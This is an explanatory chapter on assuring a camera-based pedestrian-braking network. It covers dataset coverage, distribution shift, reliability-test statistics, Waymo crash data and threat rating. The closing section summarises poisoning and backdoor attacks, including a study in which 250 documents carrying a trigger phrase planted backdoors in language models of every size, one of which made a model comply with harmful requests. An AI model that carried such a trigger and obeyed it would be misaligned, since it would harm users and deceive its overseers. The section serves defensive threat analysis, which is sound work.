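Accuracy mostly concerns the labels. In the example, a box must enclose the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. Without such a rule, one annotator would box only the visible part and another would guess at the rest.

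Balance concerns the number of samples of each class. The example requires an equal number for each sign in the Highway Code. Signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife are rare, so the developers merge them into one class, and they discard surplus images of speed limit signs. Merging is harmless if the car should respond in the same way to a deer sign and a cattle sign, but it would be a poor way to deal with a shortage of images of wheelchair users.

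A balanced training set has a different mix of conditions from the road. The braking team might make a fifth of its training images low-sun scenes so that the network learns from enough of them. If the team tested the network on the same mix, it would have to reweight the results by how common low sun is on the road.

The NASA report has a similar list: data should be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Agogino and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality. An assessor can use either list to find gaps in a dataset, but still has to judge which gaps are acceptable.

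### Separate verification data and checked labels

AMLAS adds a separate verification set to the usual training, validation and test data. Nobody tests a network on this set until the developers consider the network fit for release. Paterson and colleagues want someone independent of the development to collect and manage the set.

This separation matters because developers learn from test results. If they try 50 versions of the network on the same images and keep the best, they partly select the version that happens to suit those images, so its score will be too high even though the network never trained on them. The sets also have to differ in substance. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, and putting one in each set mainly tests what the network has memorised. The braking team should therefore keep each journey within a single set, and preferably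 reserve some towns and cars for verification.

Wrong labels can harm both training and testing. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, in which training on unreliable labels clearly reduced performance and the effects were hard to predict. Label errors in a test set limit what the team can measure. If the car is allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 but annotators overlook 1 in 100, label errors are ten times as common as the allowed misses. The test would also count a false alarm when the network detects a pedestrian the annotators overlooked.

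AMLAS relies on training the annotators and checking a random sample of labels. Sampling finds common mistakes, but a sample of 200 labels has about an 82% chance of missing a type of error that occurs once in 1,000 labels. A second annotator helps, though both may overlook the same figure in a dark image. For the hardest scenes, the team can stage encounters on a test track with dummies whose positions it knows.

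### Why no dataset covers every combination

The six features in the road-sign example have three or four values each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A team could perhaps collect images of all the plausible ones. But the braking car needs a longer list. Take ten conditions: rain, fog, height of the sun, street lighting, road surface, car speed, and the pedestrian's distance, clothing, posture and degree of concealment. With only five values for each, the number of combinations is

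5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Ten images of each combination of conditions would make about 98 million images. If labelling an image takes one minute, one person working full time would need about 900 years to label them all. Adding an eleventh condition with five values would multiply the work by five.

The team can cross out impossible combinations, and it can also settle for covering every pair of values. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes only 1,125 to cover. Each scene covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. This is a good way to find gaps in a dataset, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a dark coat, a wet road and low sun. One example of a pair is also not enough to estimate reliably how often the network fails on it.

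The team therefore has to prioritize, collecting more images of conditions where the car often encounters people, where a collision would be severe, or where there is a physical reason to expect trouble. For example, it should collect far more images of people in dark clothes on unlit wet roads than random sampling would yield. Even a complete grid omits any condition that nobody thought to list, so the choice of conditions remains a weakness.

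### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift can take several forms, and they need different remedies. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct label, such as "pedestrian". The distribution of the data, p(x, y), gives the probability of each input occurring with each label. It can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input (the rule that links images to labels), and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given a label.

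**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Other causes they list are a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that wears and vibrates, and a car designed for US roads but imported to Britain.

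**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Pneumonia is more common in winter, for example, but a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia may look much the same in any season. If a program flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, half of its flags are correct when 10% of patients have pneumonia. When only 1% have it, one flag in 12 is correct, although the program still detects 90% of cases. Hodge and colleagues also use the term when a new class appears, as when electric scooters first arrived on city streets.

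**Concept shift** means that p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, so the old answer to the same input becomes wrong. For example, tyre wear can change the right answer for a network that decides when to brake. At 50 km/h, a car that can slow down at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, while one with worn tyres that manages only 4 m/s² needs 24 metres. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the camera image is the same in both cars, but the one with worn tyres should already be braking.

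Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. A car that moves to another country may meet different weather, more cyclists and new rules about who has priority. Covariate shift is usually the easiest to notice because the inputs look different. A change in the rule linking inputs to correct labels can leave every image looking normal, so the team needs newly labelled examples to find it.

### The braking car in low sun

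When the sun is low and straight ahead, it can overwhelm a camera. Suppose that the camera is then blind, so the car relies on its radar, which misses 1 in 100 encounters. In ordinary light, the two channels together miss 5 in 10,000. As before, the figures are illustrative. The overall miss rate is the average over both conditions, weighted by how often each occurs:

miss rate = share of ordinary light × 0.0005 + share of low sun × 0.01

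Low sun occurs in 1% of the developers' test set but 10% of customers' driving, perhaps because many customers commute east in the morning and west in the evening.

| | Share of low sun | Misses in ordinary light, per 10,000 encounters | Misses in low sun, per 10,000 encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1% | 4.95 | 1.0 | about 6 |
| Customers' roads | 10% | 4.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

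The target is at most 10 misses in 10,000. The car meets it comfortably in the test but fails to meet it on the road. This is a covariate shift, like the extra rainy nights in the earlier example. A larger test set with the same mix of conditions would only have given a more precise estimate of the average miss rate for that mix, not for the road.

Separate results for low sun would have exposed the problem if the test had included enough low-sun encounters. In a test of 10,000 encounters, only 100 would take place in low sun, and the testers would expect one miss among them but could easily see none. The team should therefore collect low-sun encounters on purpose and use traffic and weather records to find out how common they are.

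By the same calculation, the car stays within the 9 in 10,000 allowed for detection only if low sun accounts for less than about 4% of encounters.

### Evidence from hospitals

Some of the best evidence about distribution shift comes from medicine, because researchers can later compare predictions with patients' records. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but its accuracy also depends on how well past data match the patients it is used on.

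Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

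Part of the disagreement with Epic's own results came from the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can predict such codes well and still be of little use to a doctor who needs to know when a patient is becoming ill. The mix of patients matters too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

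The problem persisted at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston hospitals in 2023. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550, about 10%, developed it within six hours after an alert. The paper reports a higher sensitivity, 14.7%, because its calculation leaves out septic patients whose alerts came at other times. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes, so they probably differed from those in Epic's original data. The definition of sepsis also differed, and the study could not measure how much each difference contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several validations.

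Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees, which hospitals can adjust with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

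Image networks have similar trouble at new hospitals. WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2021 by a Stanford-led group, tests models on natural shifts such as new hospitals, cameras and regions. One task is to find tumour tissue in microscope images. Networks trained on images from three hospitals were right about 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only about 70% of the time on images from another hospital. Several training methods designed for such shifts did little or no better than ordinary training.

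### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to collect real data from the place where the system will be used. The second Epic model gives only indirect support for this. All four health systems adjusted it to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without adjustment. Because Epic had also changed the type of model and dealt with earlier methodological problems, nobody can tell from this study how much of the improvement came from local data.

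Local data also could not make up for information that was not yet available when the model calculated a score. The new model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before then, and the study excluded them. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 60% of the rest. If the excluded patients count as missed, it identified about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

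Augmenting existing images costs less than collecting new ones. Developers darken or blur the images, for instance, or draw rain on them, and train the network on the altered copies. This can help where the alteration resembles what the camera will record, but poor imitations can introduce a shift of their own. Hodge and colleagues list this among the things developers should check. Drawn streaks of rain do not reproduce a wet lens or the glare of headlights on asphalt. Brightening an image imitates mild glare from a low sun reasonably well, but it does not help when glare overwhelms the real camera so much that a pedestrian leaves no trace in the pixels.

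A simulator or an image generator can also produce scenes that are too rare to collect or too dangerous to stage, such as a child in front of a car, and can do so thousands of times. The review by Hodge and colleagues describes several systems that generate objects or scenes unlike the training data. Their main purpose is to train detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs, so their success doesn't show that a pedestrian network would miss fewer people. Synthetic training images can be useful even if they are imperfect, but the team should test the trained network on real images, because if the simulator draws heavy rain wrongly, a test on its own images won't reveal the error.

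Pretraining on very large collections of images can make a network less dependent on one kind of picture. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions and released in 2021, matched an older network's accuracy of 76% on ImageNet photographs. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, CLIP scored 89% and the older network 38%. But CLIP recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than much simpler programs do, probably because its training images included few such pictures. The braking team could reasonably start from a large pretrained network, but it would still need to test the network with its own camera, since image collections from the internet probably contain few views through a dirty windscreen into the sun.

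None of these remedies would restore a completely blinded camera. With 10% low sun, the car would stay within its limit only if the radar missed no more than about 1 in 220 encounters in those conditions, instead of 1 in 100. Otherwise the team can add a sensor that glare does not affect, shade the lens, or make the car drive more slowly when the sun is low and ahead. It can also remove low sun from the operating domain, but people will still drive at sunset despite a warning in the owner's manual, so this protects pedestrians only if the car can detect low sun and respond safely.

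## Testing enough to support a reliability claim

The braking team now has to find out whether the car misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000. For a large vision network, this requires testing because, as the National Academies observe, formal proof methods do not scale to networks of that size. The committee wants an error rate for each scenario, which multiplies the work because each rate needs enough tests of its own.

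### What a run without misses proves

Let p be the true miss rate, and assume that encounters are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next. The probability that the car gets through n encounters without a miss is then

P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A car whose miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a miss. A thousand successes are therefore weak evidence. To bring that chance down to 5%, the team needs

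0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The number of miss-free encounters needed is about 3 divided by the miss-rate limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The 95% means that a car that violates the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passed is within the limit. If a company tested 100 designs that all just exceeded the limit, about five would pass, and all five would be unacceptable.

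Allowing one miss raises the number of encounters needed to about 4,740, because the formula must then include the probability of exactly one miss. The team should decide before testing starts how many misses to allow. If it plans for 2,995 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, a car at the limit gets two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly passing it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

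At the illustrative rate of one encounter per thousand hours on ordinary roads, 2,995 encounters require about 3 million hours of driving. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years.

### Good systems often fail short tests

The test can also reject a car that is good enough. A car with a true miss rate of 6 in 10,000 is comfortably within the target, but its chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss is 0.9994²⁹⁹⁵, or about 17%. The team would therefore reject it about five times out of six.

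Allowing more misses in a longer test reduces this problem. Each test in the table supports the same claim, a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a car missing 6 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 17% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 22% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 40% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 56% |
| 20 | about 29,000 | 77% |

The team can shorten the test by building a better car. With a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the car would pass the shortest test about 74% of the time. Designers therefore usually need to aim for a miss rate well below the limit they have to demonstrate.

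### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Functions that must almost never fail need far more testing. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, a team would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical test can establish rates this low. Running several independently written programs does not solve the problem, because the low combined rate depends on the assumption that they fail independently, which would need just as much testing.

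In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. A failure-free record supports a claim about a similar period of future operation, but not about one a million times longer.

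Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty in a count of k deaths is about 1.96 × √k, which is 20% of k when k is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

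These arguments show that tests alone cannot provide the evidence for such rates, but they do not show that a system is unsafe. The braking car's target is much less demanding, because it is 1 in 1,000 per encounter and the team does not have to wait for encounters to happen.

### Getting more from fewer tests

On a test track, the team can move a dummy into the car's path whenever it likes. At 60 staged encounters a day, 2,995 encounters take 50 days, instead of 3 million hours on the road. But the result applies to the mix of encounters staged on the track, so the team still has to make that mix resemble the one on the road or correct for the difference.

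Importance sampling is one way to make the correction. The testers deliberately choose difficult situations more often than they occur in use, and then give each result a weight:

weight = share of the situation in use ÷ share of the situation in the test

If rainy nights make up 1% of encounters on the road but 50% of those in the test, a miss on a rainy night counts as 0.02 misses, and any other miss counts as 1.98.

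Importance sampling works best when the testers already know where the system fails. If a network misses 1 in 20 people on rainy nights and none in other conditions, the half-and-half test needs only about a fiftieth as many encounters as a random test to give an equally precise estimate. The invented camera network also misses 1 in 2,000 people in other conditions, which account for half its misses, so the same test saves almost nothing.

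The team could also test the channels separately. About 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 for one channel. If camera and radar both pass and their misses are independent, the joint rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 encounters to show directly. But common causes can easily account for most joint misses, and separate tests don't detect them. Butler and Finelli raised this objection about redundant software. Separate tests help find the weaker channel, but the team still needs some tests of the whole car.

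Most teams also know something before the final test begins, from reviews, earlier versions and similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference turns this into a number while assuming as little as possible. Say the team is 80% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 and has no further opinion. The method chooses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. It puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the car violates the target but is most likely to pass the test anyway. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the car meets its target is at least

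0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 encounters instead of 2,995. It also gives a probability for this particular car, which the plain test could not. Its weakness is that it depends on the initial 80%. If the evidence justified only 50%, the same 1,730 encounters would support a probability of 83%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,270.

In the simple version of the method, a single miss would also make the prior evidence useless, because the least favourable beliefs would put the 80% at a miss rate of zero, which the miss has ruled out. The team would also have to argue for a lower bound on the miss rate.

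### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of encounters overnight. It is particularly useful for testing aspects of a car's behavior that physics describes well, such as braking distances and the timing of commands. The neural network that processes camera images is harder to test this way because simulated images differ from real ones, a mismatch the National Academies call sim-to-real shift.

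More simulated runs make the estimated miss rate more precise, but they do not correct an error caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. If a simulator reproduces the causes of only 60% of a car's misses, perhaps because it does not model dirty lenses or reflections from wet asphalt, a car with a true miss rate of 15 in 10,000 would score 9 in 10,000 and appear to meet its target.

The team should therefore test the simulator too, by staging some encounters on the track, recreating them in software and comparing each pair of results. The averages could match even if the simulator were too easy at night and too hard by day. A simulator that fails this comparison can still help find scenes in which the network does badly, which the team can then try on the track.

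### Shadow mode and results by situation

Manufacturers can also test a network in shadow mode during ordinary driving. The network runs in a car and records what it would have done, but does not control the brakes. Manufacturers can collect these records from thousands of customers' cars without exposing anyone to the network's errors.

The records do not include the correct answer, however, so someone has to work out afterwards which encounters the network missed. If the team checks the network only against the radar, it will overlook every pedestrian that both missed, and those misses matter most. The driver's braking helps to reveal some of them.

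Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep count of such evidence. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and maintain a separate estimate of reliability for each. With their default settings, the estimate is

reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The added numbers keep a few results from producing an extreme estimate. In one test set, a truck appeared on a foggy night only once, and the network missed it. The raw success rate is zero, but the formula gives 1 in 3, and the method marks this estimate as very uncertain. If a car cannot identify its situation with certainty, the method divides each result among the possible situations. The overall reliability is the average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

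Herd and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv12, a network that detects objects in images, using 10,000 labelled road scenes from the public BDD100K collection.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

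The overall detection rate of 0.653 looks very precise because it is based on more than 24,000 people, but it doesn't show how poorly the network performs in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a case for further testing. With only 22 people in fog, a standard 95% interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 8% to 45%. That is too wide for a safety claim, but even its upper end is far below 65%, so the data already suggest that the network should not be trusted in fog.

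These figures are not miss rates for a braking system, because they give a distant person half hidden by a car the same weight as someone directly ahead, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also used labelled photographs rather than shadow-mode records. In a separate simulation with 5,000 trials and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values, which shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

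The method assumes that the system recognises the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog soon became too optimistic. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones, and it can't give an estimate for a situation that nobody has defined. In a realistic operating domain, many situations would have little or no data.

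### When the assumptions fail

The 2,995 encounters have to be independent, and tests rarely are. If the team runs ten encounters at each of 300 places, the ten share the same background, light and road surface. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 10 and an illustrative r of 0.2, the 2,995 encounters are worth only about 1,070 independent ones. They support a limit of about 2.8 misses in 1,000, which is almost three times the target. Varying the place, the dummy and the time of day is often worth more than extra repetitions.

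The mix of situations matters just as much, because a car can pass on the test mix and still exceed its limit on customers' roads, as the low-sun example showed. Random tests also do not measure resistance to an attacker, who chooses the input deliberately.

Each estimate also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so in the strictest view the count of test hours restarts after every update. A manufacturer that updates its network every month could never complete 3 million hours of road testing on one version. In practice, the team could treat results for the old version as prior evidence, repeat the staged tests and concentrate on situations that the update was likely to affect. How much of the old evidence still applies is a matter of judgement, and with a neural network, the small size of a change is a poor reason to assume that it does.

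### What robotaxi mileage shows

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash and mileage data. Its record is the largest public test of a road vehicle that depends on neural networks. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five urban areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

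Waymo gives more detail for the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026. The figures include all crashes of each kind, whoever was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

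Chance cannot explain these differences. The injury rate corresponds to about 157 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.83 per million miles, far below the benchmark. For serious injuries and deaths, the published figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The 95% interval for that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, and its upper end is less than a fifth of the human figure.

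The human benchmark is more open to dispute than the count of Waymo's crashes. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary widely between places. The benchmark for injury crashes is 2.03 per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco.

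People also fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers by assuming that 32% go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.7 and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower, so underreporting alone does not explain the advantage. Waymo also says it could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

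Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the federal crash reports of driverless vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. They judged that only 22% of the crashes might have met this standard. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

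The paper is a preprint, and its judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree. The study is also not fully independent of Waymo, because it had to use the company's own mileage figures. No other operator publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. The results also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Still, Waymo's cars had lower crash rates under two different methods, so an error in the benchmark is less likely to explain the difference.

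There is much less evidence on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo's record contains at least one. In September 2025, according to the news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by another car. This death counts because the comparison ignores fault. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show a rate no higher than the human one. This figure is a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths plausible, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to demonstrate it.

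Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is too easy a comparison. The average includes distracted people and old cars, so a new vehicle with expensive sensors might do well largely because it brakes automatically in an emergency. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has good mileage data for attentive drivers alone. It also points to a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re that used drivers of the newest cars as a comparison group. The reply is reasonable for a city that wants fewer injuries, but it does not show whether a robotaxi would be safer than a careful driver in a modern car.

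Infobae also mentions that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but Waymo has the better argument here. The uncertainty in the comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group and on the size of the difference, so a larger human sample would do little to reduce it.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, which probably makes the injury comparison look somewhat better than the driving alone would justify. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Empty miles cannot explain the whole difference, because injury crashes involving pedestrians were also 93% less common.

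Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. Waymo publishes results by city and type of crash, but an average over millions of miles can still hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. The average also combines years of results from different software versions, and it covers whole vehicles rather than the neural networks inside them.

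The crash comparisons also covered only city streets, so they contained no evidence about how the cars would behave on freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after two incidents, in one of which three driverless cars entered a construction zone.

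## Analysing threats and protecting the data, model files and hardware

The team needs a threat analysis as well as a hazard analysis, because random tests don't measure how often someone will make the braking car fail on purpose. Both analyses start from the same two bad outcomes, a missed pedestrian and a needless emergency stop, but in a threat analysis the engineers work out who could cause them deliberately, and how.

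### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For systems like the camera network, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have. An integrity violation makes the network give the output the attacker wants, such as "no pedestrian". An availability breakdown stops people from relying on the system. For example, an attacker might make the car brake needlessly so often that drivers switch the function off, or show it images that take so long to process that the decision comes too late. A privacy compromise reveals the training data or the network's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues note that copying a model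 is often a step towards another attack.

An attacker's capabilities depend on what they can access. Some can add training images, with or without control over the labels. Others can change the training code, the finished model or the scene in front of the camera, and some can only send inputs to the network and read its outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, and in a black-box attack they know almost nothing. The braking team should plan for white-box attacks, because anyone can buy the car, remove its computer and study it for months.

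The NIST report leaves out ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around a model, such as the theft of a password for the update server. Carmakers deal with those under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. That standard has no specific guidance on neural networks, so the team needs both documents. According to BSI, the British standards body, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which experts in AI and functional safety are writing together, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

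### Rating the threats

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers begin by listing the assets, such as the training images, the file of weights and the secret key that signs updates. They describe the damage that would follow if someone altered, disclosed or disabled each asset, and rate that damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Then they trace the path an attacker would have to follow and rate how feasible it is. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5. The engineers then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk.

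The standard rates an attack's feasibility rather than its likelihood because nobody has useful statistics on how often people sabotage braking networks. One method in its annexes scores the difficulty of an attack by adding points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity for access and equipment it requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

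The table applies this method to the braking car. The scores and the scale that turns them into risk values are illustrative. Every attack in the table could kill someone, so the damage is always severe.

| Stage | Attack | Time + skill + knowledge + access + equipment | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Slip altered images into a public dataset | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17 | Medium | 4 |
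| Training | Change labels or code from inside the company | 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21 | Low | 3 |
| Model supply | Publish a pretrained network with a backdoor | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Deployment | Replace the weights through the update server | 17 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 36 | Very low | 2 |
| Deployment | Flip bits of the weights in the car's memory | 17 + 8 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 42 | Very low | 2 |
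| Sensing | Paste up a misleading pattern beside a crossing | 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 13 | High | 5 |

The pattern at the crossing has the highest risk value because the attacker needs no access to the company or the car. The other five attacks happen before the network receives its inputs or at a lower level of the system, so nobody looking at the street would see anything wrong.

"Severe" is the top damage grade, so an attack on one crossing gets the same rating as an attack on every car the company has sold. The team should therefore protect the update server much better than its risk value of 2 suggests. Scores also go out of date. If someone publishes a tool that cuts the work of breaking into the server from six months to a week, the time score drops from 17 to 1, the total falls to 20, and the feasibility rises from very low to low. The rating also leaves out motive, which can change suddenly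 when a company becomes involved in a dispute.

### Poisoned training data

The crudest form of poisoning makes the whole network worse, for instance through many wrong labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can usually detect this from ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning affects only a few inputs or one group, such as people in wheelchairs. Separate test results for that group would reveal it, provided the test images come from a source the attacker has not tampered with. A backdoor is harder to find because it affects only inputs that contain the trigger.

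Attackers have poisoned real systems. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In another incident, someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning after release. The weights of the braking car's network stay fixed in use, but if the team retrains it on recordings from customers' cars, attackers could poison it in the same way, though more slowly.

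Vassilev and colleagues also describe a danger for industrial plants that use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors because the normal signals drift as the plant ages. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses the real attack later.

Many researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker needs to poison as a percentage of the training set. This made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of material to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested on large language models whether the amount needed grows with the training set. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan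 Turing Institute.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained 24 configurations three times each, for a total of 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

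The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, increasing perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

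The finding held in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team adapted a finished model with a small set of examples, and the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

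These results concern text, and most of the experiments used simple, conspicuous behaviours. A pedestrian detector is much smaller and learns from labelled images, many of which the company may have collected itself. The results therefore don't show that 250 images would be enough to plant a backdoor in the braking car. But the company can no longer assume that a large training set would dilute an attack until it stopped working.

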